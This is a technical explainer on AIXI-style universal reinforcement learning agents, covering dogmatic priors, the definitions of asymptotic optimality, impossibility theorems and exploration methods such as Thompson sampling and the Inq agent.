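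A symmetric prior can still be dogmatic. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 0.5 for each obedient step and −1 at every step after the agent disobeys. A second environment gives the same rewards with the signs reversed. The prior gives each environment a weight of 0.49 and spreads the remaining 0.02 over a symmetric universal prior. The two environments balance at the start, but the first reward of 0.5 rules out the second environment. The first environment then has a weight of at least 0.96, so the agent obeys for ever, even if disobedience would really have given a reward of 1. Symmetry removes a bias from the score of an agent that ignores its rewards, but this agent uses its rewards to choose its actions.

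### Can training or impatience remove the threat?

Legg and Veness expected AIXI to score highly on any machine if it could first train on sample environments. In the online discussion, one participant proposed a similar remedy for the dogmatic prior, in which an operator would override the agent's controls for a while and force it to try different actions. This would work against the threat described above, since a single positive reward after a forced act of disobedience is enough to refute it.

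Another participant asked how the operator would know when to stop. A prior might give a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that blowing up the sun has wonderful results. No sensible training period would test that belief. Forced experience can correct only the errors that the operator is able and willing to test.

A very short effective horizon is another possible escape. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because no threat of hell can deter such an agent. Suppose π requires an answer that the agent is 99% sure is wrong. Obeying is worth 0.01, and disobeying is worth about 0.091 × 0.99, or 0.09. The agent therefore disobeys, receives its reward, and is free of the threat.

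This escape depends on a horizon of exactly one step. With γ = 0.3, obeying π is worth about 0.065 just before two wrong answers in a row, so the agent would still obey if ε = 0.01, but not if ε = 0.1. The escape also doesn't carry over to slot machines. If the familiar machine gives a reward of 0.5 every time, an agent that cares only about the next reward stays with it, because switching is worth at most 0.091. Impatience helps in the forecasting task only because π regularly prescribes an action that gives no immediate reward.

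### Should a Bayesian accept the dependence?

The dogmatic agent reasons correctly from its beliefs: if it believes disobedience has a 91% chance of ending all reward, obedience is sensible. Some readers found the result unsurprising, since an agent with bad beliefs makes bad decisions and AIXI still does the best it can by the beliefs it has. A universal prior was appealing, though, partly because it seemed to make the choice of beliefs unimportant. It largely does for a forecaster, but an agent's beliefs also determine which data it will ever see.

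Simplicity doesn't single out the right beliefs either. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) shows that, for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior with positive weights is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. Suppose a prior gives 0.9 to the threat and 0.1 to its absence. A code that uses one bit for the threat and four bits for its absence gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/16, each within a factor of two of the original. Under that code, a dogmatic agent is following Occam's razor. The paper proposes a different standard, intended to keep AIXI's universality without depending on the choice of code.

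Alexander and Hutter suggest that the dependence might even be useful, since there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure ability at chess, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs. This is a reasonable defence of the scale if everyone who reports a score also names the machine. It is less helpful to a designer, who has to give an agent one prior before knowing what world the agent will face.

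Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to insufficient exploration. At first the agent knows little and relies on its prior, and discounting gives it an incentive to start collecting reward early. If it then explores too little, the prior's bias never goes away. They suggest adding an exploration component that makes the agent try actions it would never choose based on its prior alone.

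## What does it mean to converge to optimal behaviour in the true environment?

An agent that explores more than is optimal under its prior lowers its expected reward under that prior. The extra exploration that Leike and Hutter suggest is therefore a mistake by the average standard, and counting it as an improvement requires a standard that does not depend on the prior. Asymptotic optimality is the main candidate, because the agent must meet it in each environment of the class separately, so an environment with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ matters as much as the simplest one.

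### Strong, weak and in mean

The definitions use the gap between the value the agent's policy has and the value it could still have. If h is the history before step t, the gap at step t in the true environment μ is

gap(t) = V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

where V*(μ, h) is the highest value that any policy can reach in μ from h onwards. Both terms start from h, so the comparison is with an informed agent that takes over at step t, in the same position. Rewards lost before step t don't enter into it, and the gap is zero even in a trap, because an informed agent couldn't escape either.

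Both values also measure rewards relative to the discount weight that remains at step t. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that the definitions would be trivial without this rescaling. The value of every policy would go to zero as the discount weights shrank, and so would every gap.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version of the standard, and Leike considers a third version, in mean. For every environment μ in the class, as t grows without limit, they require the following:

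- Strong asymptotic optimality: gap(t) → 0 with probability 1.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: [gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(t)] / t → 0 with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: E[gap(t)] → 0, where the expectation is over the histories that the agent produces in μ.

Because the gap always lies between 0 and 1, the version in mean is equivalent to requiring that, for any positive threshold, the probability that the gap exceeds it goes to zero. Kim and Lee use a more lenient form of the strong version, in which the gap only has to settle at or below a chosen number ε. None of these definitions limits how long convergence may take. Leike notes that comparable results for simpler problems usually include such a limit, but that none is possible in general environments.

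Cohen and colleagues illustrate the definitions with two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Strong optimality requires the probability of choosing the better machine to approach 1, while weak optimality requires only the fraction of plays on the better machine to approach 1.

The gap averages over the agent's own future random choices, so the differences between the three versions are easy to miss. The table compares four policies in the environment where the left button always gives reward 1 and the right button gives 0, with γ = 0.9. Each policy presses left except for occasional lapses.

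| When the policy presses right | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any step t, with probability 1/t | yes | yes | yes |
| Twice in a row, starting at any step t with probability 1/t | no | yes | yes |
| At steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on | no | no | yes |
| From step 2ᵏ until step 2ᵏ⁺¹, with probability 1/k for each k | no | yes | no |

The first policy lapses infinitely often with probability 1, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. But the expected loss before each toss is at most 1/t, so the gap goes to zero. The second policy lapses just as rarely, but after the first press of a lapse, the second press is certain. The gap is then about 0.1, and this keeps happening forever. The third policy involves no chance, so its expected gap is its actual gap, which returns to 0.1 at every power of ten. The fourth policy's lapses become less likely over time, but each one lasts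 as long as the agent's whole life before it. Whenever one ends, the average gap is about one half or more.

Strong optimality implies the other two versions, neither of which implies the other. Those two versions allow infinitely many serious mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter concede that their weak version looks somewhat arbitrary, since one could also require the number of serious mistakes to grow much more slowly than time. They chose the most lenient version of this kind that still seemed to make sense, and found that even this is too demanding for some discount schemes.

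### Behaving well after any history

In earlier work, Hutter studied a stricter property. A policy is *self-optimising* if its gap goes to zero whatever actions came before, including actions it would never choose. Unlike an asymptotically optimal policy, it can't rely on its own past exploration, so it must do well even if somebody else controlled the agent until now and never tried anything informative. Kim and Lee describe the property as roughly "off-policy asymptotic optimality", and prove that their agent does not necessarily have it.

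Hutter's theorem is that if any policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, then the Bayes-optimal policy is too. The prior can be any that gives every environment in the class a positive weight. The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy with a self-optimising one after the same history h. With w(ν | h) for the weight of environment ν after h, it uses two inequalities:

w(μ | h) × (Bayes-optimal policy's gap in μ)
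≤ Σ w(ν | h) × (Bayes-optimal policy's gap in ν)
≤ Σ w(ν | h) × (self-optimising policy's gap in ν)

The first inequality holds because no gap is negative, so no single term can exceed the sum. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value under the current weights, and therefore the smallest average gap. The last line goes to zero because each of its gaps does.

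We still need to show that the weight of μ doesn't also go to zero. Hutter shows that, if μ is the true environment, the expected value of 1/w(μ | h) never increases from one step to the next. A standard theorem then implies that 1/w(μ | h) converges to a finite value with probability 1, so the weight of μ stays above some positive number. If the weight is 0.01 and the self-optimising policy's average gap is 0.001, the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in μ is at most 0.1. If the average gap falls to 0.00001, the bound falls to 0.001.

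Leike calls this theorem a "source of great confusion" because Hutter's later statement of it was not explicit about which histories it covers. The inequalities compare two policies after the same history. If the comparison policy does well only after histories that a thorough explorer has produced, the theorem shows only that the Bayes-optimal policy would act well if it had the explorer's experience. Its own experience may contain much less exploration. To show that it acts well on its own experience, one must prove that the comparison policy also does well after the histories that the Bayes-optimal policy produces. Those histories are hard to characterise, so in practice one has to prove this for all histories.

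Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every situation infinitely often, so the agent can recover from any mistake. A simple comparison policy is enough here. It ignores everything that happened earlier, acts at random for a while, estimates the environment's probabilities from the results, and then follows the best policy for those estimates.

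If an agent acts randomly for k of the m steps in its lifetime, it loses at most a fraction k/m of the reward during the random phase and roughly another 1/√k through errors in its estimates. Choosing k = m^(2/3) makes the two losses equal. For a lifetime of a million steps, the agent takes 10,000 random steps and each loss is about 1%, ignoring constants that depend on the environment.

With discounting, the effective horizon replaces the lifetime. The random phase must keep getting longer while taking up a shrinking share of the horizon, so the horizon must grow without limit. It does if step t has weight 1/t², but not under geometric discounting.

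The two slot machines from the first section show the difference. Machine A always gives 0.5, and machine B again has a 5% chance of being the generous one. With γ = 0.9, the agent never plays B, because a failed attempt always uses up a step that carries a tenth of the remaining weight. If step t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)) instead, that step carries only a share 1/(t + 1) of the remaining weight. The agent's best plan is to play A until about step 37 and then try B.

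### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter's theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising there. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is at least weakly asymptotically optimal in this class.

Leike's version of the proof uses an environment that can be pictured as a room with a corridor. In the room, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the agent there. The other sends the agent along the corridor, which gives no reward. If the agent leaves at step t, the corridor is long enough that at most 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t is left when it returns. For γ = 0.99, a trip that starts at step 1,000 takes 688 steps.

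1. Assume that AIXI makes infinitely many trips. At the start of a trip at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, so these values go to zero.
2. AIXI's estimate of its own value converges to the true value, by the theorem on on-policy value convergence. At the start of later and later trips, the estimate must therefore go to zero too.
3. But the estimate cannot fall that low. The environment is deterministic and its predictions are always right, so its weight never drops below the initial weight w(μ). Staying in the room is worth 1/2 in this environment, so AIXI's estimate of the best available value is always at least w(μ)/2. If w(μ) is 1/1000, for example, the estimate never falls below 1/2000.
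4. This is a contradiction, so AIXI makes a last trip and then stays in the room for ever.

Now take a second environment that is identical until after the last trip, when leaving the room starts to give a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has seen the same things in both environments, so it stays in the room here too. It keeps receiving 1/2 when it could receive 1, a gap of 1/2 at every later step. The average gap therefore also approaches 1/2, so AIXI fails even the weak standard.

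Orseau named this the *good enough effect*. At some point the agent judges its current strategy good enough that further exploration no longer seems worthwhile. A Bayesian agent can be right about this in almost every environment it considers possible and still miss a change in the true environment.

The theorem covers every Bayes-optimal agent, whatever its prior, if its environment class contains all deterministic computable environments. In that respect it is more general than the result about dogmatic priors, which leaves open whether some natural universal machine would avoid the problem. A better prior would not prevent AIXI's failure to converge, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes that failure to a bad universal prior. A better prior would only change when the agent stops exploring, and therefore in which environments it fails.

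The environment in the proof is designed for one particular agent, and the improvement arrives just after that agent stops looking for it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that AIXI would do badly in an ordinary environment. The journal version of Orseau's paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), describes AIXI's behaviour as sometimes suboptimal but "still the most rational one". This is correct by the standard of average performance, because AIXI gives such late improvements too little weight to justify repeatedly walking down the corridor.

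### What no deterministic policy can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter investigated whether a different kind of agent could do better than AIXI. They considered deterministic policies, which always choose the same action after the same history, in the class of all deterministic computable environments, and proved three impossibility results.

The first result is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal. This holds for every computable discount scheme, including all the well-known ones. The proof starts with an environment that has two actions, up and down. Up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the best policy is to choose up forever.

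A strongly optimal policy can still choose down now and then, but it must eventually stop choosing it in long runs. A run is long if it covers more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight, which takes 29 steps when γ = 0.99. At the start of a long run, the policy's value is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the optimal value of 1/2. If long runs kept occurring, this gap would not go to zero, so there must be some step T after which the policy never makes one.

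The second environment is the same until step T. After that, choosing down many times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for each further choice of down. An agent following the policy never chooses down that many times in a row, so it never discovers the difference, and the policy's value is at most 1/2. An agent that always chose down would get no reward for 28 steps and then earn 1 at every step, which is worth about 0.75. The gap between the two values therefore stays at 1/4 or more.

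The second environment is computable even if the policy is not, because its program needs only the number T and the discount scheme. Since the gap is at least 1/4, the same proof rules out Kim and Lee's more lenient version for any ε below 1/4. The policy and the environment are both deterministic, so the expected gap equals the actual gap, and the proof also rules out convergence in mean.

A deterministic policy has to stop making long runs of exploration at some definite step, which can make it fail in some environments. A randomised policy can make long runs less and less likely without ever ruling them out. This is how Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), achieves strong optimality under geometric discounting.

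The second impossibility result has a much shorter proof. If a deterministic policy is computable, then so is an environment that runs the policy's program to find the action it would choose, then gives reward 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy always gets reward 0, although reward 1 is available at every step. Its gap is always 1, so it isn't even weakly optimal.

Lattimore and Hutter find this less worrying than it sounds, because the hostile environment is roughly as complex as the policy itself and the world is not usually designed to defeat a particular agent. They add that an environment containing other learning agents could be different, since each agent might need to become more complex to keep up with the others. They leave open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, but think it unlikely.

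The third result concerns agents that become more far-sighted as they age. If step t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)), the total weight from step t onwards is 1/t. At step 1,000, half of the remaining weight therefore lies at step 2,000 or later, and at step 1,000,000, half lies at step 2,000,000 or later. Under this discount scheme, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal.

The proof again uses up and down, with up paying 1/2 and down now paying 1/4. If the policy plays down from some step t until step 2t, the gap is at least 1/16 during the first half of that run. That half makes up a quarter of the first 2t steps, so the average gap at step 2t is at least 1/64. A weakly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many runs of this length. In the second environment, once the last of these runs is over, another one would unlock a reward of 1. Starting one is worth at least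 5/8, with half of the weight on 1/4 and half on 1. The policy never does, so it gets at most 1/2, and its gap is at least 1/8 at every later step.

This argument fails under geometric discounting, because a long run has a fixed length. Bursts of 29 steps can become rarer and rarer until they take up almost none of the agent's time, and the average gap can still go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal under geometric discounting, though it is not computable. Leike explains these results with a general condition that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each exploration takes up a fixed share of its time so far.

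A growing horizon therefore allows Bayes-optimal agents to converge in ergodic Markov decision processes, but in the class of all computable environments, a horizon that grows in proportion to age makes even weak optimality impossible for deterministic policies. Discount weights of 1/t² have both effects. The settings differ because exploring an ergodic process to any given accuracy takes a fixed amount of time, whereas rewards in a general environment can depend on first completing a task as long as the agent's horizon.

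### Where the two standards disagree

The average standard and asymptotic optimality can recommend opposite actions even in a simple problem. An agent can either take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, or open a door and never come back. Behind the door, the reward is either 1 for ever or 0 for ever. The prior gives probability 0.3 to the good outcome and 0.7 to the bad one, and the discount factor is 0.99.

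Never opening the door has an average value of 0.5. Opening it at once has an average value of 0.3. If the agent takes the safe action for 500 steps and then opens the door, its average value is

0.5 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) + 0.3 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.4987

because only about 0.66% of the discount weight lies beyond the first 500 steps.

| Policy | Average value | Final gap if the door is good | Final gap if the door is bad | Converges |
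|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| Open at once | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Open after 500 steps | 0.4987 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The policy that never opens the door is best by the average standard, but it fails to converge because its gap stays at one half if the door is good. Both policies that open the door are strongly optimal. Once the agent is through, its choices no longer affect its reward, so its gap is zero whichever world it is in, even though with probability 0.7 it will earn nothing for ever.

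An agent that opens the door at once and one that waits 500 steps are both asymptotically optimal, although waiting raises the average value by almost 0.2. Waiting 1,000 steps would raise it further, to about 0.49999. Among converging policies, none has the highest average value, because waiting longer would always increase it. The average value approaches 0.5 as the wait grows, but reaches it only if the agent never opens the door, and an agent that never opens it does not converge to optimal behaviour.

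The example also shows why Hutter's theorem doesn't guarantee that the Bayes-optimal policy converges here. At any time before the door is open, let x be the expected discount factor, counted from that time, at the moment the policy opens the door. This is 1 if the policy opens the door immediately and 0 if it never does. The gap is then 0.5 × (1 − x) if the door is good and 0.5 × x if it is bad. The two gaps add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. Even if somebody else kept the door shut for a million steps, no policy could take over at that point and be close to optimal in both worlds. Therefore no policy is self-optimising for this class, although many are strongly optimal.

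The expected loss from opening the door after 500 steps is very small only when calculated from the start. An agent that reaches step 501 with the door still closed has learned nothing about what lies behind it. From there, opening the door is worth 0.3 and leaving it closed is worth 0.5, as at the start. An agent that reconsiders its plan at every step, as AIXI does, will leave the door closed. To converge, the agent has to open it even though, by its own beliefs, doing so reduces its expected value by two fifths.

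## Which agents converge, and how do they explore?

To converge in every environment of a large class, an agent needs a rule for when and how long to explore, and the rule must be able to override the agent's beliefs about which action is best. The agent must explore enough to discover improvements, but not so much that exploration itself keeps its performance below the optimum.

### Why single random steps are not enough

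The simplest rule is to explore at step t with probability 1/t. The agent then explores infinitely often but spends an ever smaller share of its time exploring.

Exploring for ever is still not enough in general environments. Suppose that up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0, but that after step 1,000 two downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 at every later step. An agent that expects no reward from down chooses it only when exploring, so it has to explore at two successive steps. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, the chance that it chooses down at both t and t + 1 is at most about 1/t². Summed from step 1,000 onwards, this is about 0.001, so the agent will almost certainly never find the reward. If the reward requires five downs in a row, the total chance is at most about one in four trillion.

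Cohen, Catt and Hutter note in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that simple random exploration is enough in Markov decision processes, where the agent returns to the same situations and can combine what it learned on separate visits. A chatbot, by contrast, never returns to an earlier state of a conversation.

An agent can avoid the problem by committing to explore for many steps in a row, or by reducing its chance of exploring only as less remains to be learned. It can also explore at a fixed low rate forever and accept a small permanent loss. An optimistic agent needs no random exploration, but its simplest guarantee covers only finite classes of environments.

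| Agent | Convergence | Environments | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst agent (2011) | weak | all deterministic computable ones | geometric |
| Optimistic agent (2012) | strong | any finite deterministic class | geometric |
| BayesExp (2014) | weak | all computable ones | geometric |
| Thompson sampling (2016) | in mean | any class that can be put in a list | any with a finite sum |
| Inq (2019) | strong | all computable ones | any with a bounded horizon |
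| AIQI (2026) | strong, up to a chosen ε | any class that its predictors cover | geometric or steeper |

### Bursts of exploration

Lattimore and Hutter gave the first positive result alongside their impossibility theorems. Their agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments. It takes the best action for the first environment on the list that agrees with everything it has seen. At each step n, it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n. The burst lasts log n steps, and the agent chooses each action in it by tossing a coin.

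Under geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1. The proof goes as follows.

1. The agent moves down its list only when its current environment makes a wrong prediction. It never moves past the true environment μ, which makes none, so it eventually settles on some environment ν for good.
2. Suppose that planning with ν kept leaving a large gap for a fixed share of the time. Bursts would then start at such moments infinitely often. At these moments ν must be wrong about the results of the best policy for μ. Otherwise the agent, planning with ν, would have found that policy or one just as good.
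3. Once the bursts are longer than the effective horizon, each has the same small chance of matching the best policy for μ by luck. One of them therefore succeeds with probability 1. This exposes the error in ν, and the agent drops it, which contradicts step 1.

The agent can expect to spend fewer than 100 of its first million steps in bursts, so they lower its average performance only slightly. But the guarantee doesn't bound how long convergence takes. With γ = 0.9 and an effective horizon of 44 steps, bursts reach the required length only around step 10¹⁹, and each then has about a one in 18 trillion chance of matching the right actions. The agent also can't be strongly optimal, because bursts never stop occurring and it must finish each one it starts.

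No program can always find the first environment that fits, so the agent is not computable. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a program with access to random numbers could run it on a smaller class of environments, such as Markov decision processes with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards. They also expect AIXI to become weakly optimal if it is given a similar exploration component.

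BayesExp, published in 2014, is a Bayesian agent with an exploration component. It normally acts like AIXI. When the information it could expect to gain within an effective horizon exceeds a threshold, it ignores reward for a whole horizon and does what it expects to be most informative. The threshold falls slowly to zero. Because the exploration is planned, it doesn't depend on random actions happening to form a useful sequence. But the agent must still explore for long stretches, and the guarantee is again only weak asymptotic optimality.

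Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, call this adjustment irrational. Suppose an agent knows that one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. If the agent only wants information, it tries the first option because its return is more uncertain, even though the most it can return is less than the least the second can.

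### Optimistic agents

An optimistic agent explores only what might be better. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) begins with a finite class of deterministic environments. The agent considers those that fit its history, picks the one where it could achieve the highest value, and follows the best policy for that environment. If an observation contradicts the environment, the agent discards it and chooses from the rest in the same way.

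In the earlier slot-machine example, the optimistic agent tries machine B at once because B might pay 1, whether the probability of that is 5% or one in a million. If B pays nothing, the agent goes back to A and never plays B again.

Contradictions can happen only finitely often, because the class is finite. After the last one, everything the agent sees agrees with its chosen environment, so it receives the value it expected. No remaining environment has a higher optimal value, and μ is one of them, so the agent does at least as well as the best policy for μ. From then on its gap is zero, even if it never learns which environment it is in.

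Sunehag and Hutter also limit the number of mistakes. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap exceeds ε at no more than

(number of environments) × ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ)

steps. The reason is that a mistake can occur only within one effective horizon before a contradiction. With ten environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 460 steps. The theorem that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal doesn't apply here, because its proof needs environments that can change arbitrarily late.

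When environments are random, the history may never contradict a wrong one. The agent then discards an environment once the probability that environment gives to the history falls below z times the highest probability given by any environment in the class. Bad luck can make the agent discard μ, so the guarantee is slightly weaker. With probability at least 1 − z × (number of environments − 1), the gap eventually stays below any chosen ε. For 11 environments and z = 0.001, this bound is 99%.

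A bound that grows with the number of environments soon becomes too large to be useful. Sunehag and Hutter later replaced the number of environments with the number of *laws*, rules that each describe only part of an environment. With 20 independent parts and two possible laws for each, there are 40 laws but more than a million environments. They also extended the approach to infinite lists of environments by letting the agent add new ones gradually, with error bounds that depend on how fast it adds them.

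They defend optimism as rational in a weaker sense than maximising expected reward. An optimistic agent may choose an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 over one that returns between 0.7 and 0.8, because its best case is higher. If every return in each range is equally likely, this choice lowers the expected return from 0.75 to 0.525. The loss might be worthwhile when the agent faces a long series of choices but can plan for only a short part of it. This justification doesn't apply to an agent that can plan its whole life, and their strict axioms still require such an agent to be Bayesian.

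### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) adapted it to general environments in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Their agent explores by drawing one environment at random, with its current beliefs as the probabilities, and following the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon. Then it draws again from its updated beliefs. The effective horizon leaves out only a negligible share of the discount weight, and that share shrinks over time, so later runs cover more of what the agent cares about.

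The agent that gives a 5% probability to machine B being generous plays B in about one run out of 20, so the chance that it still hasn't tried B after 100 runs is about 0.6%. AIXI with the same beliefs and γ = 0.9 never tries B.

The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate. Under Thompson sampling, the agent has some chance of following the best policy for any environment that still has weight. Suppose each plausible environment has a weight of at least 0.05. Then the agent follows the best policy for any one of these environments over the next horizon with probability at least 0.05² = 0.0025, since it may have to draw the same environment twice. If its overall predictions are accurate to within 0.00001, its predictions about each of these policies are accurate to within 0.00001/0.0025 = 0.004.

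Each of these policies must therefore have nearly the same value in all the plausible environments. Let ρ be the environment the agent has drawn. The best policy for μ has about the same value in ρ as in μ, and the best policy for ρ is at least as good in ρ. The best policy for ρ also has about the same value in μ as in ρ, so it must be nearly optimal in μ.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which does not imply convergence with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe Thompson sampling as weakly but not strongly optimal. Weak optimality doesn't follow from Leike and colleagues' theorem, because an agent can converge in mean without being weakly optimal.

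Strong optimality can fail, as the following example shows. In the true environment, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. For every number k, the agent also considers a rival environment that is identical until step k, after which three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. The rivals' weights are proportional to 1/k². When the agent draws a rival whose step k has passed, it presses down repeatedly and gets no reward, which refutes every rival up to that point.

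If this happens at step s, the later rivals still have a total weight roughly proportional to 1/s. As their starting steps pass, the chance that each new draw picks one of them approaches this weight, so the agent is certain to draw one eventually. The failed runs become rarer but never stop, and with γ = 0.9 each one pushes the gap above 0.1.

The theorem holds for every discount scheme whose weights have a finite sum, including weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), for which no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Under this scheme, a run based on a bad draw can last far longer than the agent's life so far, which can keep the average gap from converging to zero, but convergence in mean requires only that such draws become improbable.

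Researchers still propose Thompson sampling when Bayesian agents explore too little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests it as a way to address AIXI's failure to converge. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies it to several agents playing one infinitely long game whose rules they don't know. If every player's policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, their play converges to an equilibrium, in which no player can gain if only that player changes policy. Leike and colleagues also bound the regret of Thompson sampling in environments where the agent can recover from mistakes.

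### How Inq explores

Until 2019 nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that an agent with a bounded horizon can be, by constructing one called the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq). Most of the time Inq does what AIXI would do with the same beliefs. Otherwise it takes a step of an *expedition*, a plan chosen only for the information it would give the agent.

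Inq measures learning by how much its beliefs change:

information gain = Σ w(ν | after) × log [ w(ν | after) / w(ν | before) ]

For example, an agent that assigns 5% probability to machine B being generous would gain log(1/0.05), or about 3.0, from finding that it is, and log(1/0.95), or about 0.05, from finding that it isn't. The expected gain from playing B is therefore about 0.2. Playing A has an expected gain of zero.

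For every length m, Inq works out the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. The plan specifies what to do after each possible observation along the way. At each step, Inq takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. This applies to an expedition that would start now and to those that could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. Over all lengths and starting times, the upper limits add up to exactly 1, so the probabilities never exceed 1 in total.

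Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. It completes one only if it happens to choose the same expedition at every step. For a two-step expedition, the chance of choosing it is at most 1/12 per step, so the chance of completing it is at most 1/144. For a three-step expedition, the chance of completing it is at most 1 in 46,656. Not committing keeps Inq's gap small, though it looks wasteful, because after one exploratory step another is still unlikely. Under bursts and Thompson sampling, the gap keeps jumping because the agent does commit.

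Inq also avoids the problem with exploring with probability 1/t, because its chance of exploring doesn't fall merely because time passes. In the environment where two downs unlock a reward, pressing down twice stays informative until Inq has tried it, so the chance of a two-step expedition can't fall to zero before then.

### Why Inq converges

The proof requires a prior with finite *entropy*, which is the amount of information the agent would expect to gain by learning exactly which environment it is in. Cohen, Catt and Hutter ensure this by making the prior's weights fall slightly faster with complexity K, in proportion to 2^(−(1+ε)K) instead of 2^(−K). The agent then expects to gain only a finite amount of information, and the rest of the proof takes five steps.

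1. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment μ never falls below some positive number. This is the same fact that supports Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies.
2. The chance of each expedition goes to zero. If the chance is p at each of m steps, Inq completes the expedition with probability pᵐ, and the formula for p implies an expected gain of at least p/η. So the expedition adds at least pᵐ⁺¹/η to what Inq can expect to learn. These amounts cannot add up to more than m times the entropy, where the factor m allows for overlapping expeditions. In μ, the expected sum of pᵐ⁺¹ over all time is therefore at most m × η × entropy / w(μ), so p must go to zero.
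3. The total chance of exploring also goes to zero. Expeditions of M steps or more never have a combined chance above 1/M, and only finitely many kinds are shorter.
4. Since the chance of the most informative m-step expedition goes to zero, its expected gain does too. Every other m-step plan is even less informative. If Inq's predictions for some plan still differed from those of μ by a fixed amount, trying that plan would be informative, because μ has kept its weight. So the predictions become accurate for every m-step plan, including plans that Inq doesn't follow.
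5. Choose m large enough to cover almost all of the discount weight. The policy that is best by Inq's beliefs is then nearly best in μ, and Inq almost always follows it for the next m steps. With m = 459 and a chance of exploring below 0.00001 at each step, for instance, it strays with probability less than 0.5%. The gap therefore goes to zero with probability 1.

The fourth step gives Inq accurate beliefs about actions it does not take, which AIXI lacks. But the bound in the second step shows that exploration could last a very long time. Suppose the entropy is 10, w(μ) is 0.01 and η is 1. The bound then allows an average of at most 100,000 steps at which the chance of a one-step expedition is at least 0.1. For five-step expeditions, it allows about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps at which the chance is at least 1/200.

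None of this contradicts Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 theorem, which covers only deterministic policies. There is no definite step after which Inq stops making long runs of exploration. As long as its beliefs allow for a hidden improvement, it has a positive chance of making the run needed to find it, even at a very late step.

The fifth step needs a single m that works at every age, and a bounded horizon provides one. If the horizon keeps growing, Inq's predictions may never become accurate over its full length. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

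Inq is also not computable, and no computable policy can be strongly optimal here, even if it uses random numbers. One way to show this is with an environment that calculates the probability of each of the policy's actions and rewards only the least likely one. With two actions, the policy then earns at most about half the available reward, so it isn't weakly optimal either. Inq does become computable if the class of environments is finite.

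### Early tests of Inq

In 2019 Cohen, Catt and Hutter compared an approximate version of Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling on two grids, of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. Each grid had one dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent was in the dispenser's cell. They set γ to 0.99 and η to 1, and averaged the results over 50 simulations. The agents planned only 6 steps ahead, using 600 samples of possible futures for each search.

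On the smaller grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On the larger one, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. The Thompson sampler probably did worse because it often sampled an environment where the dispenser was more than 6 steps away. With no reward within reach in that environment, it moved at random, while Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit new cells.

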